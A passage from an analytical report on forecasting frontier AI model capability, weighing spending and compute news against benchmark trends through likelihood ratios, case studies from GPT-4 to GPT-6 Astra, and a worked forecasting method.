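The 85% is high because record spending is normal in this industry. The annual growth rates that You found for Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute spending work out to steady increases of about 41% and 32% per quarter. At that pace, each company would set a spending record every quarter, whatever happened to its models.

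Even if the 95% were 100%, so that record spending came before every model that beat the trend, the ratio would be only 1.18 and the forecast would rise to 34%. The ratio becomes large only if record spending is rare before ordinary models. If the 95% stayed the same but record spending came before only 20% of ordinary models, the ratio would be 4.75 and the forecast would rise to 67%.

With the original inputs, learning that spending had not reached a record would be much more informative than learning that it had. Spending falls short of a record in 5% of cases where the model beats the trend and 15% of cases where it doesn't. That ratio of one-third would lower the forecast from 30% to about 13%.

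A forecaster can overstate the evidence by counting the same spending repeatedly. Ten articles about one compute bill are still one piece of evidence, but a forecaster who multiplied the odds by 1.12 for each article would go from 30% to 57%. A forecaster can also count the extra compute twice, once directly and again through the ratio. Once the forecast includes the compute, the ratio should be based on a comparison of developers making similar increases in compute, and among them the decision to spend probably reveals even less.

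### Which news is more informative

News is more useful when it is about a choice the developer made after seeing results and would probably have made differently if the results had been different. The probabilities in this table are again illustrative guesses. Each row starts from a 30% chance that the developer's next release will beat the trend.

| News | Probability if the model beats the trend | Probability if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | New forecast |
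|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record spending | 95% | 85% | 1.12 | 32% |
| Total compute bill well above plan | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 39% |
| Final run made larger than planned | 15% | 5% | 3 | 56% |
| Shift to a smaller model | 20% | 25% | 0.8 | 26% |
| Long delay with no reason given | 20% | 40% | 0.5 | 18% |
| Run abandoned | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 10% |

An abandoned training run is strong evidence that the model looked poor, because a developer would seldom write off the money it had spent on a model that looked good. But this is evidence only about that model, and the developer may release a different one, built by a better method, under the expected name. The forecaster therefore needs to decide in advance which model the forecast is about.

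Delays are harder to interpret. Meta postponed its largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, amid doubts about its performance. But according to a ChatGPT-6 analysis of Anthropic's S-1 filing, published by Hetzscholdt (2026) in *Anthropic S-1*, Anthropic put off pre-training a frontier model for more than a month to protect it better against theft. If that is right, the delay is not evidence of a weak model. Late chips or a crowded release calendar could also cause a delay.

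A delay also raises the score the model has to beat. The best models gain about 14 ECI points a year, so the trend rises by 3.5 points in three months. A model released three months late may be better than the one the developer first planned and still fall below the trend for its new release date.

A developer's shift to a smaller model is a weaker warning about the next model's capability than it was before reasoning training, which helped GPT-5 outperform GPT-4.5. The shift is more worrying if it follows a large training run with disappointing results.

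Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 shows how hard it is to interpret spending above plan. Its compute bill rose by 77%; at its usual growth rate, it would have risen by about 41%. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million just before its share sale, although $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations also contributed to that change. Choosing to pay extra for short-term compute at such an awkward time is roughly what a costly signal should look like.

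But demand from customers could explain the purchase, since revenue rose by 47% in the same quarter. Compute probably grew by less than spending did, and Anthropic might have needed all of the added compute to serve its customers. The extra spending would be better evidence about the next model if Anthropic had also reported that most of it went to a training run and that the company had enlarged the run after seeing early results.

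Even then, a forecaster would need to know whether the developer had made the run larger or repeated it, since two failed runs can cost as much as one successful run of twice the size. Under the table's guesses, a forecaster would also learn that a developer had enlarged its final run in only about 8% of cases. Usually, the spending total will be the best evidence a forecaster has.

### Evidence from other industries

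Research on ordinary companies suggests that unexpected spending carries some information. In *An Examination of Long-Term Abnormal Stock Returns and Operating Performance Following R&D Increases* (2004), Allan Eberhart, William Maxwell and Akhtar Siddique studied 8,313 cases between 1951 and 2001 in which firms unexpectedly raised their research and development spending by a significant amount. They found that the firms' operating performance was unusually good afterwards. Their shares also did unusually well, which suggests that investors had been slow to recognise the value of the increase.

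This finding is a reason not to dismiss spending news, but it doesn't support a large adjustment to a forecast of an AI model's capability. The study looked at *unexpected* increases, whereas investors and forecasters already expect AI developers to spend much more every year. It measured profits and share returns over several years, and a developer can become more profitable without its next model beating the trend. The results also don't show whether the firms did well because their managers already knew of promising projects or because the extra research produced new ones. A decision to spend would reveal private knowledge only in the first case.

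## Checking past spending reports against how the models performed

AI developers have released far too few flagship models for a study as large as Eberhart, Maxwell and Siddique's, which covered 8,313 cases. But for eight models from 2023 to 2026, outsiders have at least some evidence of both the computing behind the model and how well it performed. The expectations below use the earlier estimates that, if methods stay the same, ten times the training compute adds about nine ECI points or multiplies the time horizon by about four.

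### The steps from GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI's early models gave people good reason to link compute with capability. A comparison in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* implies that GPT-2, from 2019, took about 10²¹ operations to train. GPT-3's size and training data imply about 3 × 10²³, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵. Training compute therefore grew about 300-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and about 70-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

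Users could see the difference between GPT generations. Wildeford recalls in *GPT-5* that GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could follow some instructions, and GPT-4 could pass a bar exam and help with programming.

A 70-fold increase in compute should have multiplied the time horizon by about 13. The time horizon actually grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, according to Epoch AI. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for roughly 70% of that gain, which leaves about 30% for better methods.

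Outsiders couldn't have made this calculation in advance, because OpenAI kept GPT-4's training compute secret. Leaked figures, which SemiAnalysis examined, later suggested that OpenAI used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. GPT-4 is good evidence that a much larger training run can produce a much better model, but nobody had forecast its performance from a report of its cost.

### Orion and GPT-4.5

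Orion, OpenAI's next large model, is a better test because journalists reported on both its cost and its early results before its release. In November 2024, The Information reported that Orion improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that it wasn't reliably better at programming, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*. Gülen (2024) writes in *OpenAI Orion is facing scaling challenges* that OpenAI staff found Orion had matched GPT-4 after only 20% of its training. In December, The Wall Street Journal described the two costly training runs in *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (Seetharaman, 2024). Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had expected the model around mid-2024, according to the excerpt on Slashdot.

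A forecaster could have made two estimates from these reports. At typical rental prices, $500 million buys about 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations, or 14 times GPT-4's compute, which should add about 10 ECI points. The staff's finding suggests a smaller gain. If Orion matched GPT-4 a fifth of the way through training, the full run used five times the compute needed to match it, which should add about 6 points. But the staff may have compared Orion with a later, improved version of GPT-4, and the gain over the original would then be larger.

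OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, that comes to between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ operations, or 6 to 27 times GPT-4's compute. The extra compute alone would be expected to raise the score by 7 to 13 points, and GPT-4.5 scored about 12 points higher than GPT-4.

GPT-4.5 was therefore about as good as its compute implied, but most people found it disappointing. Wildeford points out that it didn't improve on the best existing models, which by then included reasoning models such as o1. According to Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI believes that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and that this was "a big disaster" from the company's point of view.

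Claude 3.6 Sonnet is a popular name for an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's chief executive has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train", so OpenAI may have spent about ten times as much on a model that was worse at one of the most valuable uses of AI. A forecaster could have used the Orion reports to predict fairly well how much GPT-4.5 would improve on GPT-4, but would have been wrong to predict from them that OpenAI would take the lead.

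### Why OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5

Forecasters expected GPT-5's training run to be much larger than GPT-4.5's. In June 2025, two months before GPT-5's release, traders in a small play-money prediction market, Manifold's *How much compute will be used to train GPT-5?*, gave about an 11% chance that it would use less than 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Their median estimate was about 7 × 10²⁶. One commenter extrapolated the trend in the largest training runs to 10²⁷.

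Epoch AI later estimated that training GPT-5 took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. By that estimate, the traders' median was more than ten times too high, an error equivalent to about 10 ECI points.

OpenAI's chip supply should have made the traders doubt the largest figures. At the end of 2024, the company had the equivalent of about 390,000 H100s. A run of 10²⁷ operations would have used all of them for 75 days at 40% utilisation, leaving none for customers or experiments. OpenAI was adding chips quickly, but if it had delayed the run until more arrived, the model would probably not have been ready by August. Wildeford also notes that the computing power for a model ten times the scale of GPT-4.5 wasn't due until the end of 2025, when OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Texas would complete its first phase.

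A chip shortage explains why GPT-5 wasn't a hundred times larger than GPT-4, but not why it was smaller than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had already trained. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 was smaller mainly because reasoning training had become a much cheaper way to improve a model. OpenAI could have applied this training to GPT-4.5, but a larger model takes longer to attempt each practice task, so every experiment would have been slower and more expensive. OpenAI would also have needed more high-quality practice tasks.

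OpenAI was short of time as well. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at programming, and some people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. A smaller model also costs less to serve to hundreds of millions of users, but Epoch AI isn't sure how much that mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it into a small one.

Wildeford's explanation is less encouraging. He suggests that GPT-4.5 may not have been a useful starting point for GPT-5 because larger pre-training runs no longer brought enough improvement. He guessed from GPT-5's speed that OpenAI had built it on a smaller model, probably GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. OpenAI hasn't said which model it used, so outsiders can't rule this explanation out. But Epoch AI's explanation fits better with GPT-4.5 improving about as much as its extra compute implied, and with OpenAI returning to very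 large training runs a year later.

### Why GPT-5 seemed both a leap and a disappointment

GPT-5 used about 2.4 times GPT-4's training compute, which should have multiplied the time horizon by about 1.7, but the measured increase was 25-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for about a sixth of that increase, compared with 70% of the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

Someone who wrongly assumed that GPT-5 had 100 times GPT-4's compute, and didn't account for better methods, would have predicted a 17-fold increase, which is much closer to the truth than the 1.7-fold increase implied by the actual compute. Two large errors can cancel, so an accurate forecast is weak evidence that the forecaster's reasoning was right.

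Many reviewers compared GPT-5 with the newest models and saw only a small step, although the 25-fold gain suggests a leap. GPT-5 scored below Claude Opus 4.1 on a software engineering test and about level with Google's and xAI's best models on difficult science questions, according to Wildeford. It made progress in advanced mathematics, but no more than the trend implied. Daniel Litt, a mathematician who tests AI models, found no noticeable improvement in mathematical work.

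Both impressions are consistent with the same steady progress, because they compare GPT-5 with different earlier models. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4. If the time horizon grew 25-fold at a constant rate between those releases, it grew by about 12% a month. At that rate, it would have grown only about 1.6-fold in the four months between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.

GPT-4 seemed more impressive than GPT-5 partly because OpenAI released fewer notable models between GPT-3 and GPT-4 than between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Users had already tried GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3 before GPT-5 arrived, so they had seen most of the improvement gradually.

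The choice of tests also affects how large a gain looks. Epoch AI compared the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4, using popular benchmarks on which the older model in each pair had struggled. Such benchmarks leave plenty of room for improvement, so they tend to make both gains look large. But Epoch AI had to use later versions of GPT-4 for some tests, which makes GPT-5's gain look smaller than it was.

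Wildeford had predicted GPT-5's time horizon by extending the past trend, without using spending data. The prediction was 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 4.4 hours, and METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. This forecast was much more accurate than the Manifold traders' compute estimate, although the two were estimates of different quantities.

### GPT-6 Astra and the return to larger runs

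In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Its main reason was that further growth in reasoning training would soon require a larger total budget. OpenAI was also about to receive many more chips.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company said the model's training run was its largest ever and used more than 100,000 chips at the Stargate site, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said they were Grace Blackwell chips (PC Gamer, *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, 2026). Aidan Clark, a research vice-president at OpenAI, told reporters that the company had used them for pre-training, according to 吕's Chinese news report *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026).

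There seems to be no public estimate of Astra's training compute in FLOP. Greg Brockman declined to discuss the model's size or design in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, which covers the group's recent research on the subject up to late November 2026, lists no study that estimates Astra's training compute.

By a rough calculation, 100,000 Blackwell chips at 40% utilisation perform about 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations a day. They would pass the middle of the range for GPT-4.5, about 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations, in 35 days and the top in 73. Pre-training a leading model usually takes weeks or months, so Epoch AI's prediction was very probably right.

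If the run lasted 90 days, it used about 7 × 10²⁶ operations, 14 times GPT-5's compute. That should add about 10 ECI points. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra's score at release as 166, which is 16 points above GPT-5. The usual 14 points a year would have added 15 over the 13 months between the two models, so OpenAI's largest training run produced a model almost exactly on the trend.

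Astra's lead over the most recent models was again smaller, at only 4 points over OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 2 over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The gain over Sol varied greatly between tests. Astra scored 65% on a set of scientific computing tasks, compared with 22% for Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, Astra scored 61.2, Sol 60.9 and Fable 5.1 65.7.

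Forecasters had little information before the release. In August 2026 the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*, repeated a rumour that Astra had 10 trillion parameters, compared with an estimated 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. If OpenAI had increased the training data in the same proportion, Astra would have used about 31 times GPT-4's compute, or 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations. This is close to the estimate based on the chips, but the agreement may be a coincidence. OpenAI has confirmed neither parameter count, and many large models use only part of their network for each token, so total size can be a poor guide to compute.

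Astra doesn't show how soon even larger runs will follow. In 2025, You estimated that no new pre-training run would reach 10²⁷ operations until 2027, according to Transformer. Astra's chips would take about 130 days to perform that many operations at 40% utilisation, or about half as long with less precise arithmetic. Nvidia's Huang has said 400,000 chips will be available for what comes next.

### Llama 4 Behemoth and Grok 4

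Meta described Behemoth as the largest of its Llama 4 models. Epoch AI calculated from its size and training data that training it would take about 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is only 37% more than the 3.8 × 10²⁵ used for Meta's previous largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, and enough to add about 1 ECI point.

Behemoth didn't clearly outperform rivals' best models on benchmarks, and Meta postponed its release. The training run was hardly larger than the last one, so any substantial improvement would have had to come from better methods. The result therefore isn't good evidence that larger training runs had stopped working.

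Epoch AI estimates that Meta's main AI laboratory was using the equivalent of about a million H100s by the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would take about a day and a half to perform as many operations as Behemoth's training run. A developer's largest model can therefore be modest even when its investment in data centres is enormous.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did spend heavily on training. Epoch AI puts the cost of training Grok 4, released in July 2025, at around $500 million. At typical rents this would buy about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. xAI owned its chips, which probably made them cheaper to use, so the true figure may be closer to the 4.6 × 10²⁶ that Epoch AI estimates for the earlier Grok 3. Either way, Grok 4 had at least five times GPT-5's compute.

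If the two models had been trained with equally good methods, Grok 4 should have been 6 to 9 points ahead of GPT-5, but they were roughly level. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force their way to a result". Lohn added that good algorithms are hard to develop, whereas money is "costly, but easy".

xAI's spending still helped it produce a strong model. Although the company was young, Grok 4 performed about as well as the best models of much more experienced rivals, and GPT-5 did not beat it on two tests of abstract reasoning. A report that a developer who is behind is spending heavily may therefore be a good reason to expect it to catch up, but not to expect it to lead.

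### Whether the developer with the most compute has the best model

If compute decided which developer led, a ranking by compute should resemble a ranking by capability. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's laboratory 1.00 million and xAI 0.62 million. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap widely, but Anthropic was almost certainly using much less compute than OpenAI.

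In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on the ECI, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level, although OpenAI had about 1.5 times Anthropic's compute. If OpenAI's training runs were larger in the same proportion, the difference would be worth only about 1.5 ECI points, which Anthropic could cancel with slightly better methods.

The gap in research compute was smaller still. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference, while Anthropic used about 60% of its compute for research. Applying those shares to their chips gives OpenAI only about 20% more research compute than Anthropic. Anthropic's compute spending has since grown faster than OpenAI's, so a comparison from the end of 2025 may not describe the chips that trained models released eleven months later.

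xAI's position was different. It became part of SpaceX in February 2026 and is now called SpaceXAI. SpaceX owns Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch AI describes as the world's largest AI data centre. But on 10 November 2026, Musk said that Grok 4.8, which the company had not yet released, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to the International Business Times UK. Musk had every reason to praise the model, so the admission is believable, though it is less precise than a benchmark score.

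A company can own the largest data centre without using the most compute for training. SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, whose models compete with Grok, so anyone who predicted Grok's rank from Colossus 2 would have counted some of Anthropic's compute as SpaceXAI's. xAI was probably only fifth in compute at the end of 2025, with about a third of OpenAI's. At the Llama rate, a difference of that size in training compute corresponds to about 4 ECI points.

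### What so few cases can show

The table lists the eight cases. Each expectation covers the effect of compute alone, except the one for Grok 4.8, which is the conclusion a reader might have drawn from the news.

| Model | What people knew or heard before release | Estimated training compute (10²⁵ FLOP) | Expected result | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Almost nothing about its cost | 2.1 | Time horizon 13 times GPT-3's | 36 times |
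| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | At least two runs at about $500 million each, with weak early results | 12–57 | 7–13 ECI points above GPT-4 | About 12 points above, but not the best model |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (postponed in 2025) | Meta's largest Llama 4 model | 5.2 | 1 point above Llama 3.1 405B | No clear lead over rivals |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | xAI was using a very large data centre | About 30–46 | 6–9 points above GPT-5 | About level |
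| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Traders' median estimate was 70 | About 5 | Time horizon 1.7 times GPT-4's | 25 times |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | A rumour of 10 trillion parameters | Undisclosed, perhaps 70 | 10 points above GPT-5 | 16 points above |
| Grok 4.8 (unreleased on 10 November 2026) | SpaceX owned the largest data centre | Undisclosed | Best model | "Not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | Anthropic had a third less compute than OpenAI a year earlier | Undisclosed | 1–2 points behind OpenAI's best | Top of the ECI, roughly level with OpenAI's best |

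OpenAI's models improved at every step from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra, including the one step where training compute probably fell, so knowing whether compute had risen would not have helped predict whether the next model would be better. The size of the compute increase also did not reliably predict the size of the gain. GPT-4.5 used about 13 times as much compute as GPT-4 and gained about 12 points in 23 months, while Astra used perhaps 14 times as much as GPT-5 and gained 16 points in 13 months.

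Comparisons with the trend are even scarcer. GPT-5 and Astra both followed years of record spending by OpenAI, and neither clearly beat the trend. But even if half of all models that follow record spending beat it, two in a row would miss it a quarter of the time. These two cases are consistent with the earlier guess that record spending often comes before ordinary models, but they are too few to confirm it.

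Developers rarely announce failed runs, so the public record probably makes large runs look more successful than they are. If six of ten large runs succeed and outsiders hear about only one of the four failures, the visible success rate is six in seven, or 86%, instead of 60%. Outsiders know about Orion's difficulties only because people close to the project talked to journalists. Reporters may cause some bias in the other direction, since an expensive disappointment makes a better story than an expensive model that works as planned.

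The record also depends on how developers name their models. According to a rumour that Wildeford repeats, OpenAI considered the name GPT-5 for GPT-4.5, o1 and o3. If it had given the name to GPT-4.5, people would now cite GPT-5 as a very large run that disappointed. If it had given the name to o1, they would cite GPT-5 as a great advance that needed hardly any extra training compute.

The compute estimates are uncertain too. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* labels an estimate "confident" if it should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, "likely" if within a factor of 10, and "speculative" if within a factor of 30. At the Llama rate, these errors are equivalent to about 4, 9 and 14 ECI points, so the error in even a confident estimate could be as large as many of the gains in the table. If GPT-5 used three times as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, it used slightly more than the lowest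 estimate for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI therefore says only that GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5.

Some published compute estimates can't test the link between compute and capability because they are derived from benchmark scores. When a developer reveals too little about a model, Epoch AI sometimes estimates its training compute as the amount an efficient model would need to reach the same scores. On models whose compute Epoch AI knew, this method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI apparently used it for an early estimate that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations to train. That is about half the lowest figure implied by Epoch AI's later research on the chips and the length of the training run.

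Estimating a model's training compute from its performance assumes the relationship that the forecaster wants to check. Models that perform better will seem to have used more compute, so compute will appear to predict performance even if it doesn't. Anyone who adds cases to this record should use only compute estimates based on the chips and the length of the training run, or on the model's size and training data.

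## Combining a spending report with measured performance in a forecast

A forecaster should start from the trend in measured performance and adjust the forecast for a spending report only to the extent that the report implies unusual growth in training compute. The weight to give the report also depends on how far ahead the forecast is. Once the model is released, test results replace nearly all of this reasoning.

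### Step 1: start from the trend forecast

The best ECI score rose by about 14.2 points a year between September 2024 and June 2026. That is the slope of a straight line fitted to the scores of the 13 record-setting models Epoch AI lists for that period, from OpenAI's o1-mini to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Every record was within about 2 points of the line.

Claude Fable 5.2 broke that pattern. It scored 174, while the line stood at 168 on the model's release date, 9 November 2026. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call the score notable but "just one data point".

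Astra's score had been 166 when OpenAI released it. According to Globaia, a website that charts the index, Epoch AI recalculates every score as it adds models and benchmarks, so older scores can shift by a few points. Forecasters should therefore record the date of the scores they use.

After one surprising record, it isn't obvious which trend to extend. The table gives three forecasts of the best score in May 2027.

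| Starting point in November 2026 | Assumed pace | Forecast for May 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| The fitted line, at 168 | 14 points a year | 175 |
| Fable 5.2's score of 174 | 14 points a year | 181 |
| Fable 5.2's score of 174 | 25 points a year | 187 |

The lowest forecast is hard to believe because it implies a gain of only one point in six months. The highest uses Anthropic's recent pace. Anthropic's best score rose by 24 points in just under a year, from the 150 that Claude Opus 4.5 scored in November 2025.

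*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's running page of notes, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by about a factor of two. OpenAI did so in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic began large-scale reasoning training later. If that is right, Anthropic's faster pace may continue, but there is no reason to expect it to double again. If instead AI assistance caused most of Anthropic's speed-up, as METR tentatively concluded, the pace could keep rising.

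The middle forecast, 181, is a reasonable compromise. The three forecasts differ by up to 12 points, a larger adjustment than most spending reports could justify, so a forecaster should choose the trend before looking at any budget.

METR's time horizons give a second trend. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks, which would become about 86 hours in six months at the same pace. The tenfold yearly growth agrees well with the ECI trend, since a gain of 14 points corresponds to roughly a ninefold increase in time horizon.

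The time horizon's growth rate is more reliable than its value in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. As of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. A forecast that the time horizon will triple is therefore safer than a forecast that it will reach 86 hours.

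Doubling the time horizon is not equally hard at every length, however. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the systems as tasks that take 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily. GPT-5's 25-fold gain over GPT-4 took the time horizon from about 5 minutes to 137, so roughly half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, came below 30 minutes, where progress is easier. Current models are well past 30 minutes, so today's trend is a better guide to the next doubling than the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

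Even a careful trend forecast can look wrong within weeks. In January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. Claude Opus 4.6 was then released with an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the January forecast much too conservative. METR changed the tasks in the meantime, but its November figure of 27 hours is close to the original median, so one early surprise was a poor reason to abandon the forecast.

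### Step 2: ask how much of the compute is unexpected

These trends already include the benefit of ordinary growth in compute. Two short formulas isolate the rest:

unexpected compute = (next model's training compute ÷ last model's) ÷ usual growth over the same period

adjustment in ECI points = 9 × log₁₀(unexpected compute)

The 9 is the estimated gain from ten times the compute with unchanged methods. If compute grows at the usual rate, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the forecast does not change.

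An increase in spending can therefore lower the forecast. You found that Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year. If the company announced that its spending would only double next year, and the same were true of its training runs, unexpected compute would be about one half and the adjustment would be −2.7 points.

Chip supply may make such a slowdown more likely. New AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Bogaart and colleagues. A developer whose compute grows fourfold a year must take a larger share of new chips each year. If its growth fell from fourfold to 2.5-fold, the adjustment would be about −2 points for each year of slower growth.

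Suppose a forecaster wants to predict how capable a developer's next flagship model will be. The model is due a year after the last one, and the forecaster reads that the developer has budgeted $12 billion for "training". The developer and all the figures in this example are invented.

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Last model's ECI score | 170 | Assumed to be public |
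| Last model's training compute | 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Assumed estimate from its chips |
| Reported budget | $12 billion | Assumed to cover a year of research compute |
| Cost of the final run | $2.4 billion | Assumes a fifth of the budget |
| Next model's training compute | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Assumes $2.60 per H100-equivalent hour and 40% utilisation |
| Growth in training compute | 8.9 times | Calculated |
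| Usual growth in a year | 4.5 times | Assumed |
| Unexpected compute | 2.0 times | Calculated |
| Full adjustment | +2.7 points | Calculated |

The trend alone predicts a score of 184. The compute estimate, taken at face value, would add 2.7 points, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of three. If developers' training runs also tend to differ from the usual growth by about a factor of three, a high estimate is as likely to come from an error as from an unusually large run. The forecaster should then add only half of the 2.7 points, or about 1.3, which gives a central forecast of about 185.

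The interval should become slightly narrower, because the forecaster now knows something about the size of the run. Assume that the trend forecast had an 80% interval of 6 points either way, about as large as its miss on Fable 5.2. A factor of three in compute is worth 4.3 points. Independent errors combine as squares, so all the other causes of error account for about 4.2 points. Combining two equally reliable guides to the compute halves the squared error from that source:

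√(4.2² + 4.3² ÷ 2) ≈ 5.2

The 80% interval narrows from 178–190 to about 180–190. So a $12 billion budget, for a run nine times as large as the last, raises the central forecast by about one point.

The assumed rate of usual growth affects the adjustment more than the other inputs might suggest. If the estimate of Astra's compute is roughly right, OpenAI's training compute grew only about 2.7-fold a year between GPT-4 and Astra. Using that rate instead of 4.5 would make the full adjustment nearly 5 points and half of it a little over 2.

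A forecaster could test the method on two past models, using compute estimates that appeared after their release. For GPT-5, extending the trend from OpenAI's o3-pro, released two months earlier, gave a forecast of 150, which matched GPT-5's actual score. But GPT-5 had only about a tenth of the compute expected from the usual growth since GPT-4.5. The full adjustment would have lowered the forecast to 141, and half the adjustment would have lowered it to 145, so knowing the compute would have made the forecast worse.

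The trend from GPT-5 predicted a score of 165 for Astra. Astra used perhaps 14 times as much training compute as GPT-5, rather than the usual five. Adjusting fully for the extra compute raises the forecast to 169, and making half the adjustment raises it to 167. Astra first scored 166, which Epoch AI later revised to 169. The half adjustment was therefore as accurate as the trend on the first score and two points closer on the revised one.

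The forecasting method failed on GPT-5 because it assumes that training methods improve at their usual pace, whereas OpenAI used less compute partly because it had found a better training method. A small training run is therefore a weaker reason to lower a forecast than a large run is to raise one, unless the developer cut the run for lack of money or chips. Two cases are too few to establish how much weaker it is.

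Some forecasts based on larger inputs have also been too high. Before GPT-5, Ryan Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments that more reinforcement learning and successful large runs could raise the time horizon to eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's time horizon was little more than a quarter of that. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) calculated that the time horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 in 2024. Progress had sped up, but the much larger training runs had not produced a very large jump.

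After accounting for the compute, a forecaster could adjust the forecast again for what the decision to spend suggests about the model's capability. When record spending is routine, the likelihood ratio for that decision is so close to 1 that the second adjustment is not worth making.

### Step 3: weigh compute and trend by how far ahead the forecast looks

For a model due within a year or so, the release date may predict performance better than training compute does. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared the two predictors using 38 models and six benchmarks.

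They tried three ways of predicting a benchmark score from each input. The simplest was to fit an S-shaped curve directly to the scores. In the other two, they first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it to a score. One measure was the main factor behind a model's results on many benchmarks, like the general ability that Ruan and colleagues found. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers.

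To imitate real forecasting, each method was fitted to earlier models and tested on the next group to be released. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, for the best models at each date.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the general factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

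Release date gave the most accurate forecast and beat compute on both indirect routes. But when Pimpale and colleagues tested single predictors on all the models, including small ones, compute was more accurate, with an error of 10.2 points compared with 14.6 for release date. Compute helps to distinguish a small model from a large one released on the same day. Among the best models, size rises with release date, and the date also reflects better methods.

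The test was small, and some of its forecasts reached only two months ahead. Its compute figures covered only pre-training, so it couldn't show whether a good estimate of total training compute would do better. Outsiders seldom have such an estimate. Pimpale and colleagues later used release dates to forecast how well leading models would work as agents, because most developers no longer disclosed their compute.

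The forecasts for January 2026 cover three tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the predicted score is 54% for models with a simple set of tools and 87% for models with the best available setup. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the corresponding figures are 55% and 66%. On RE-Bench, which covers AI research engineering, the predicted score is 0.73, where 1 is the level of a human expert.

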